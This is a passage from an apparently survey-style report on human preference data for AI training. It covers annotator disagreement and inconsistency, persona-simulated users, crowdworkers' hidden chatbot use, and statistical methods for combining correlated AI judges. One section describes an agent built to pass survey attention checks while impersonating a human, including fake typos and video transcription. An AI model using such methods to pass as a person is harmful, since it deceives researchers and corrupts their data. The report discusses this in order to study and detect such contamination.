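Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, which lets researchers measure how much annotators disagree.

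Pooled training can still be a reasonable choice when people's values differ. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for a blind comparison of four models. On the first answer, participants chose a model tuned to their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, one tuned to everybody's ratings 28.5%, and the untuned model 22.0%. Most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared, and the extra gain from personal tuning was borderline statistically significant.

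### When two answers are both acceptable

A forced choice can create disagreement by making people reject an answer they would otherwise accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For example, a question about Malaysia's independence might have two good answers: 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

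For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two people accepted more than one of the answers. Training on a single winner would discard the others. The 79% figure mainly reflects participants' willingness to accept most answers. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each person had accepted answers at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of different cultural viewpoints.

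### Responses that may not be preferences

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators have a view to report at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers say such people have non-attitudes, meaning they answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

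The paper distinguishes four kinds of response, depending on how much they tell a developer about the annotator's values:

| Response | What produces it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
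| Measurement artifact | The task or interface distorts the answer, or the annotator misreads it | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

Consistency tests can help distinguish the causes of annotator disagreement. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. These tests can miss differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently even though they are answering different questions.

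Ghafouri and colleagues applied such tests to PRISM and to PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice. In 20% of them, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, annotators rated three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

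The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which identical material received scores at least 15 points apart, calling 25 of them non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. They picked these cases for being inconsistent, so the result doesn't mean that most PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. Some of the cases may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM showed several answers together, so a bland greeting could have scored higher next to worse answers.

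One reply is that all this is ordinary noise. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many preferences that people form on the spot. But they object that some inconsistency depends on the wording or order of the question, and that some of it pushes ratings in one direction, so it doesn't average out.

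In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts. Suppose five people rate a prompt 20, 30, 40, 70 and 80, and anything above 50 counts as harmful. The majority finds it harmless, but if the people who gave 20 and 30 are removed for failing the consistency tests, the verdict changes to harmful.

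Removing annotators at random would probably cause some of these flips too, because it also changes close votes. The scale may also partly explain the link between consistency and strictness. An annotator who gives nearly every prompt 90 or more has no room to differ by 15 points, so very strict people can look consistent automatically. The experiment doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

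### Does filtering silence minorities?

Removing inconsistent annotators could exclude a group whose views a developer ought to hear. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, although small effects are possible. This is some reassurance that such filtering wouldn't disproportionately remove, say, older or more conservative annotators.

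But the people the filter removes do rate prompts as less harmful. If some of them are sincerely more permissive, the filter excludes a minority opinion even though it doesn't target a demographic group. This is a concern because in the PRISM simulation, one group did worse even though the average outcome looked fine.

A developer can reduce the danger by filtering out unstable answers rather than the annotators who gave them. If an annotator scores a reactor prompt 100 and then 0, the developer could discard or repeat that item and keep the annotator's steady judgments on other subjects. Reporting the verdicts with and without filtering would also help. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse a model serves a minority than a model tuned to that group would.

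Having annotators judge even a small share of items twice would make these choices better informed. Most preference datasets have no repeat judgments by the same person, so researchers can't tell whether an unusual vote is a mistake or a firmly held view.

### Can AI judges reproduce human disagreement?

A single verdict from an AI judge doesn't show disagreement, so researchers have tried to get disagreement from several models, from one model's uncertainty, and from models role-playing as different people.

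Several models together can at least help find contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares the labels of 13 models with those of human coders. The models agreed with the coders much less on texts that divided the coders, and they disagreed more with one another. The study measures disagreement among the models using p, the share of models that give a text the label 1. A standard formula is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all 13 agree and about 0.5 when they split seven to six.

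This is a useful warning signal, but models may not split the way people do. The models might divide seven to six where 90% of people agree, or divide for a different reason. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) therefore uses the measured distribution of human labels as its target instead of a single correct answer. It also cites earlier work in which a large panel of judges was equivalent to only a few independent votes because the judges shared errors.

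Asking one AI judge the same question repeatedly can only reveal how uncertain that model is, which bears little resemblance to human variety. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tests whether this uncertainty correlates with human disagreement. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human judgments, the correlation was weak in most settings, and one small Llama judge showed none when comparing pairs. On 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, the correlation was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. *Diverging Preferences* found that length was the most common cause of split preferences, so the judge's uncertainty may miss some of the splits that matter most.

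Models that write answers have a similar problem. In Meta's experiments, making a model's choice of words more random didn't reliably produce a wider range of values, but asking for diverse values did, so the models can express views that they don't express by default.

One possible response is to give an AI judge a persona. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each returning participant, using the person's demographics, values and written wishes for how AI should behave. It ranked the same four models after either reading the participant's real conversations or holding its own.

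| Who chose the favourite | Match with the participant's favourite |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings from the same session | 68.8% |

The simulated overall rankings looked much better. The strength of preference for each model correlated at 0.98 or more with the human results, but the comparison covered only four models, and one version of the simulation swapped the top two. A persona can therefore be good enough to identify which model is more popular overall and still be a poor substitute for a particular person.

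The simulated users were also too alike. Given the same open-ended instructions, they discussed a narrower range of subjects than people did, especially when talking about their emotional wellbeing. They favoured stock debates such as universal basic income and avoided starting conversations about abortion or Israel and Palestine. Their rankings also showed severe position bias. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model shown as best 45% of the time and the last only 7%, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time.

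Every simulated user had a persona, so these results don't show how much the personas helped compared with a plain prompt. Kirk and colleagues describe their method as relatively naive, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. Newer methods that train models specifically to imitate users may do better. The 68.8% also reflects a limit on how well any imitation can do, since participants' ratings and rankings of the same conversations, given minutes apart, often pointed to different favourites.

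### From labels to documents

When training relied on human labels, a developer decided whose values counted by choosing annotators and combining their votes. With a constitution, whoever writes the principles makes much of that decision, and in the original Constitutional AI this was the developer. Anthropic sought public input on the principles in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), and OpenAI did so in 2025 for its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

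In public input of this kind, people judge rules rather than answers, and the two can give different results. PRISM collected both kinds of judgment. Its participants wrote their own short "constitutions" and rated how important different qualities were in a model. They largely agreed on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Ratings for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely. People drafting rules would have little trouble agreeing that a model should be accurate, but they would still have to settle more divisive questions, such as whether it should reflect users' values.

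People's written preferences seem to be stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the statements they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But the importance people assigned to a quality in the survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. For example, a person may sincerely ask for brief answers and still prefer a longer one when they see it.

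Turning such statements into answers that people like is also difficult, even when people endorse the statements. In PRISM-X, some participants tried a Llama model whose prompt included a summary of their wishes and past choices, while others tried one given only their demographics. Across both groups, people chose these models less often than the same kind of model without personal information. Much of the difference came from the personalised models' shorter answers, and a larger model with a better prompt might do well.

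A constitution can also hide disagreement that labels would have recorded. People who read "respect the user's beliefs" in different ways can all vote for that principle, and the AI judge then applies one reading to every answer. Xu and colleagues point to courts as a model here. A court must issue one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions with it, so later judges can see what the minority thought and why.

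## What became of quality control for crowdworkers?

Researchers still use the old checks on crowdworkers, but the checks are much less effective now that a worker can give the task to a chatbot that passes them. Companies that sell expert judgments have added automated interviews, screen monitoring and human review. AI judges go through tests that closely resemble the old checks, but the tests work differently when one rater supplies every label.

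### The classic tools

Language researchers took up crowdsourcing widely after a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues showed that the combined judgments of non-experts could match those of experts, as Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, recount. Individual workers could still be careless or dishonest, and six tools became common for dealing with them:

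| Tool | How it works | What it catches | What it misses when there is no single right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Candidates label sample items before paid work starts | People who can't do the task | Later carelessness, and good annotators whose taste differs from the tester's |
| Gold items | The developer mixes in items with trusted answers | Random clicking and misread instructions | Poor judgment on close pairs, which have no trusted answer |
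| Attention check | A question contains an instruction, such as "select disagree" | People who don't read | People who read but don't think |
| Repeated items | The same pair returns later, perhaps in a different order | Unstable answers | Steady habits, such as always choosing the longer answer |
| Time limits | The platform flags very fast work or cuts off slow work | Clicking through unread text | Slow carelessness, while a tight maximum penalises careful reading |
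| Redundancy | Several annotators label each item and the majority wins | Independent mistakes | Shared biases and sincere minority preferences |

Gold items are especially hard to use with preference data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing and motivating annotators, treats an ideal label as a random draw from the population's preferences. Under this model, if 70% of people prefer answer A, an honest annotator has a 70% chance of choosing it.

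If a developer uses ten such pairs as gold items, counts the majority's choice as correct, and requires eight correct answers, only 38% of honest annotators would pass. With pairs on which 95% of people agree, 99% of honest annotators would pass, compared with about 5% of people who guess. Easy gold items therefore separate honest annotators from people who guess, but passing them is weak evidence that someone can judge hard pairs.

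Having several annotators label each item makes it possible to check quality without an answer key. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted annotation, keeps a label if at least three of five annotators chose it independently, which it describes as typical practice. That independence is hard to guarantee once annotators can consult the same chatbot.

### Crowdworkers with chatbots

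For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words in June 2023. The team trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. Of the 46 new summaries, the classifier labelled 21 as machine-written at a 50% confidence threshold and 15 at a 98% threshold, which gives the paper's estimate of 33% to 46%. Keystroke records supported the classifier's labels, as it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

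The sample was small, and the team had chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found a similar rate of use, about a third, among 168 workers on Prolific. They then assigned another 720 people to different deterrents. Directly asking workers not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy it, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. But workers who received the direct request included fewer of the abstract's essential keywords in their summaries. Asking people afterwards was also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted to it.

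Later estimates of AI use vary widely, partly because of the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed about 50 people each on Prolific and MTurk about drones and privacy in summer 2025. Based on signs such as pasted text, they suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the data.

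The most direct evidence on crowdworkers' use of AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026), which matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users to records of 712,930 Prolific submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% figure excludes other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month.

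This is compatible with the 2023 estimates, which came from summarizing medical papers, a task most Prolific studies don't include. It is reassuring for survey research but less so for preference data, because about half of the assisted submissions included a choice, rating or exact answer, and Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended text. ChatGPT use was also more common in longer and better-paid submissions. Comparing long answers for hours is that kind of work, so the rate for preference labelling could be well above 1%.

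Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment. Prolific recorded a payment decision for 60 submissions whose ChatGPT exchanges showed that the study banned AI, and all 60 workers got paid.

Researchers often have to rely on weak clues to detect AI-written responses. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and the most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

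### Passing an attention check without a person

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an agent that completes online surveys without a human. The agent takes on a persona with an age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and makes plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

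This shows that the checks can fail, but not how often anyone uses such an agent. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. The study's lead author, a Prolific employee, thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because their quality was poor and real chatbots outperformed people on the survey. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine its detector.

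*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found more cause for concern. The share of participants who failed its tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

Some newer checks still separate people from agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. This gap may not last, because Westwood's agent already transcribes a video's audio and has a model describe one frame from every three seconds of footage.

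### AI feedback that nobody has declared

If an annotator pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice, the dataset records a human preference, but the label is AI feedback. This is worse than declared AI feedback because the developer doesn't know which model or prompt produced the label and can't repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. The developer has also paid a human annotator's rate for a label that a model could have produced for much less.

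Assigning several annotators to each pair can hide chatbot use, because labels copied from the same chatbot match, which raises agreement and makes the data look more reliable. If each of three annotators independently has a 20% chance of copying the same chatbot, at least two will copy it on about 10% of pairs, and its choice will become the majority label.

Such labels also distort tests of AI judges. Suppose a judge agrees with unaided people on 70% of pairs, but 20% of the "human" labels in the test are copies of its own verdicts. Measured agreement will be 76% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%), and the developer will overestimate how often the judge agrees with people.

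### How companies check their experts

Expert work begins with stricter selection. According to Bianet, a Turkish news outlet, platforms such as Mercor interview applicants by video with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers and how they speak. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. Speaking fluently and at a good pace is a different skill from spotting a bad diagnosis. Bianet also found experienced applicants who saw no pattern in who got hired.

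Checking credentials at sign-up doesn't establish who does the work later. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training platforms, driven by large differences in pay between countries. MTurk had the same weakness. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that people traded worker IDs on Facebook.

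Companies therefore also watch people work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises interviews by New Scientist, quotes a former AI trainer who broke the ban on chatbots before his employer promoted him to catch others. A program took screenshots at random moments, and he checked them for open ChatGPT tabs or telltale folder names on the desktop. This mostly catches careless cheaters, since a worker can use a chatbot on a phone. Monitoring also puts workers' privacy at risk. Bianet reports that Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

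Senior workers then review the results. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, reviewers are instructed not to use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Clues include repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, in case this helps annotators hide their AI use. This also makes false accusations hard to contest.

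Two of the people 404 Media interviewed worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Models can also flag labels for review. If a reward model trained on other annotators' choices scores response A far above response B, a developer might recheck a label that favours B. Flagged labels are worth rechecking, but a flag is a poor reason to delete one, because the annotator may have a sincere minority taste and many flags may be wrong, as in OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT.

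### Time pressure and shifting rules

Some annotators describe conditions that make careful work difficult. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed study, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union's survey may attract people with grievances, so these shares may not hold for all data workers.

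A rater of Google's AI products told the Guardian that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, according to an extract in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). A communications expert told Bianet that her client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay if she went over. The rubrics kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and colleagues feared that one badly rated task would end their contract.

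Another worker, whose job was to compare two models' answers, told AlgorithmWatch for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that the platform Outlier suspended their account for an unspecified policy breach and paid them nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

Strict checks under these conditions can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. One trainer interviewed by New Scientist started using AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, and eventually ran everything through it. Screening for AI text also misses sabotage. A contractor told 404 Media that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, which the older method of inserting questions with known answers (gold items) would probably have caught.

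### The same tools for AI judges

Most of the classic tools have a counterpart for AI judges:

| Tool for annotators | Counterpart for AI judges | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Comparing models on trusted labels before choosing one | The chosen model may label the whole dataset |
| Gold items | Benchmarks such as JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 | Public items can leak into a model's training data |
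| Attention check | Checking that the verdict follows from the stated reasons | Following a simple instruction is easy for a current model |
| Repeated items | Asking again with the order or wording changed | Repeating an identical prompt reveals little about bias |
| Time limits | A cap on how much the judge writes before deciding | Speed is no sign of carelessness |
| Redundancy | A panel of judges | Different models can share errors |

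JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on subjects such as mathematics and coding, so its trusted labels don't depend on taste. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model scores four answers, one of them correct. It also includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good reward model scores every right answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one colour. This fixes one fault of gold items, but neither benchmark can establish which of two condolence letters is kinder.

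Some developers also give AI judges the annotators' training materials. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, reused its human guidelines for AI judges after removing the sentences about using language models. Each prompt also included up to eight labelled pairs from a trusted set as examples. Pairs used as examples can't also serve as secret test items, so a developer needs other pairs to check the judge.

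A benchmark score, like a qualification test, may not predict how well a judge will do the real work, because the work may differ from the test. Position bias, for instance, can be slight on one task and strong on another. A judge may also pass a consistency test only because it repeats the same biased verdict.

AI judges differ from crowdworkers in motive. A model doesn't tire after six hours or rush to earn more, so a developer has less need to scatter gold items through the work to catch lapses. Those items also gave crowdworkers a reason to be careful, since failing them could mean losing pay. An AI judge has no pay to lose, so gold items can only measure its errors.

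A fault in a single AI judge can also affect more of a dataset than a fault in one annotator. If 50 annotators each label 2% of a dataset and one of them always picks the longer answer, at most 2% of the labels are affected, and the developer can drop them. If the only AI judge favours length, the bias can affect every pair in which one answer is longer. Relabelling is cheap once someone notices the fault, but a random set of gold items can easily miss one confined to a single subject. Suppose a judge gets 30% of medical comparisons wrong and these make up 5% of the data. Among 100 random gold items, about five will be medical, and the judge will get one or two of those wrong. To find the fault, the developer needs many more medical gold items, labelled by doctors without a chatbot's help.

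## Can methods for combining noisy human raters be used on AI judges?

Methods for combining noisy human raters still help a developer find weak AI judges and give them less influence. They are less useful for showing that a panel's verdict is right, because they assume raters make mistakes independently, and AI judges often make the same mistakes.

A panel of judges can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. All five are right on 33% of items, exactly four on 41% and exactly three on 20%, so the majority is right on 94%. Five cheap judges could then beat one expensive judge that is right 90% of the time.

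Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting treats raters as independent and equally reliable. The best-known alternative, the Dawid-Skene model, allows reliability to vary between raters but still assumes they are independent.

### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each rater's reliability without an answer key. The method starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to work out the most probable true labels, and repeats the two steps to improve both estimates.

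Every rater gets an error table, usually called a confusion matrix, which lists how often the rater gives each possible label for each true label. Here is a made-up table for an AI judge with position bias:

| | Judge picks the first answer | Judge picks the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 90% | 10% |
| Second answer is better | 40% | 60% |

A vote for the first answer is weak evidence, because it is 2.25 times as likely when the first answer is better as when the second is (90/40). A vote for the second answer is 6 times as likely when the second is better (60/10). Majority voting counts the two votes equally, while weighting them by the error table corrects for the judge's bias toward the first answer.

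The method has four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional true label.
2. Fill in the error tables by counting how often each rater gave each label to the items with each provisional label.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each true label is for every item.
4. Repeat the counting with these probabilities, so that an item with an 80% chance of being "first" counts as 0.8 of a "first" and 0.2 of a "second". Stop when the numbers no longer change.

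The third step uses Bayes' rule. If p(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and the n raters gave an item the labels v₁ to vₙ, then

P(true label is k) ∝ p(k) × P(v₁ | k) × P(v₂ | k) × … × P(vₙ | k)

Each P(v | k) comes from that rater's error table, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, regardless of which answer is better, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The strong judge picks the first answer and the two weak ones pick the second. The odds that the first answer is better are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4, so it has an 80% chance of being better even though it lost the vote. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, take logarithms to write the same rule as a weighted vote. The strong judge's vote then has a weight of 2.20 and each weak judge's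 vote 0.41.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that the procedure can settle on estimates that are only locally optimal, so the starting guess matters. If that guess is a poor majority vote, the resulting error tables can reinforce its mistakes.

The original model also treats every item as equally hard. GLAD, a 2009 model, estimates each item's difficulty and each rater's ability, so a mistake on a close pair counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one. In GLAD, difficulty can lower a competent rater's accuracy towards chance but never below it, so the model cannot describe trick items well, such as a confident wrong answer that fools most judges.

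### What happens when judges copy one another

Independence here means that, once the true label is known, one rater's mistake does not make another rater's mistake more likely. Human raters also violate this assumption. In OpenAI's summarization project, taking the majority vote of three annotators improved agreement with the researchers by less than it would have if the annotators' errors had been independent.

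Suppose a panel has five AI judges, each right 80% of the time, but three are versions of one model and always give the same verdict. These three decide every vote, so the panel is also right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge.

The Dawid-Skene model doesn't solve this problem. It starts from the majority vote, which is always the trio's verdict, so it estimates that the trio is right 100% of the time. The two independent judges each agree with the trio on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so their estimated accuracy is 68%. Further rounds don't change these estimates. A developer who trusted them would drop the only two judges that add information.

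### The effective number of judges

A standard formula shows how much shared errors cost. If n raters have errors with the same variance, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is c, then the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n times that of one rater. Independent raters would achieve the same variance with a panel of

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The effective number of judges is n when c = 0 and 1 when c = 1. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, so at this correlation no panel counts as more than two independent judges.

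The formula describes an average, and the effect on a majority vote depends on the pattern of errors. Suppose five judges each have an 80% chance of being right on any item, but they all give the same verdict on half the items and vote independently on the other half. The correlation is then 0.5. Their majority is right 87% of the time, compared with 94% if they always voted independently, and adding more judges can't raise it above 90%. In the panel with the identical trio, the average correlation is only 0.3 and the effective number is 2.3, but the majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

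The AI judge panels that have been measured provide far fewer independent votes than they have judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these cases, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction". They shared this bias, so adding a tenth judge with the same tendency wouldn't have helped.

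*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation, 0.21, among ten judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between AI systems, one system seemed significantly better only when the team ignored the correlation between the judges' errors.

### Stronger models, more similar mistakes

Choosing strong judges from different companies may not avoid the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared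 with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even after accounting for shared company and architecture.

These percentages aren't values of c, which measures whether two judges are wrong on the same items. In a choice between two answers, two judges that are both wrong always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to c. It has the same form as kappa, but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared.

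For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91% instead, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The measure equals the correlation c when it uses only the models' votes, there are two options, and the models are equally accurate. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

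Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of this pattern. When the key is wrong and every good model answers correctly, all of them appear to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. However, in their 2026 tests, Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies.

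Strong judges still make fewer mistakes overall than weak ones, but adding a second strong judge helps less than its accuracy suggests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example, though its models answered legal questions rather than judging answers. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, while the majority vote of 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time. Fifteen models with independent errors, each right just 70% of the time, would have produced a correct majority about 95% of the time. On the questions where models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

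Shared mistakes also distort the ranking of the models under evaluation. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The other models gained credit for making the same mistakes as that model and lost credit for correct answers where it was wrong. This made weaker models look better than they were and stronger models look worse. A panel with shared errors could similarly underrate a new model that avoids them.

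### Weighted panels in practice

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed replacing a single AI judge with a panel of smaller, diverse models. Most such panels average their scores or take a majority vote, according to *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), which tests whether the older statistical methods do better.

Ahn had five AI judges of unequal quality score news summaries, conversations and translations. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models. The table shows how closely the ranking from their combined scores matched people's ranking, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Entries labeled "Sample" are averages over random samples of 50 items.

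| Method | Summaries, all 1,600 | Sample | Conversations, all 360 | Sample | Translations, all 19,725 | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| GLAD | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.419 | 0.405 |
| CARE | 0.544 | 0.534 | 0.688 | 0.662 | 0.418 | 0.405 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

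The judges gave scores, so the baseline is an average rather than a majority vote. With all the items, the Dawid-Skene model improved on the baseline by 0.034 for summaries, 0.023 for conversations and 0.007 for translations. With 50 items, the gain for summaries shrank to 0.003 and the gain for translations became a small loss.

The method has too little data because a five-point scale requires a 25-cell error table for each judge, or 125 cells for the panel. With 50 summaries, 86% of these cells contained fewer than five observations.

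AGORA, which Ahn designed, needs only 25 numbers for the same panel. It assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ. Each judge has a sensitivity α, which measures how sharply its scores respond to quality, and a threshold β for each step up the scale:

P(score is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β_k)))

A harsh judge has high thresholds, and a judge that scores almost at random has a sensitivity near zero, so its scores hardly affect the result. The model uses the order of the scores, with 4 between 3 and 5, so it can be fitted with fewer items than a table in which the scores are five unrelated labels.

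The gains were still modest. A single open-weight model outside the panel, gemma-4-31B, scored 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432 on the full sets, about as well as AGORA's combination of the five judges. But a developer needs human labels to identify such a judge in advance. When the panel was the five best judges, including gemma-4-31B, AGORA beat that model alone by 0.015 to 0.046.

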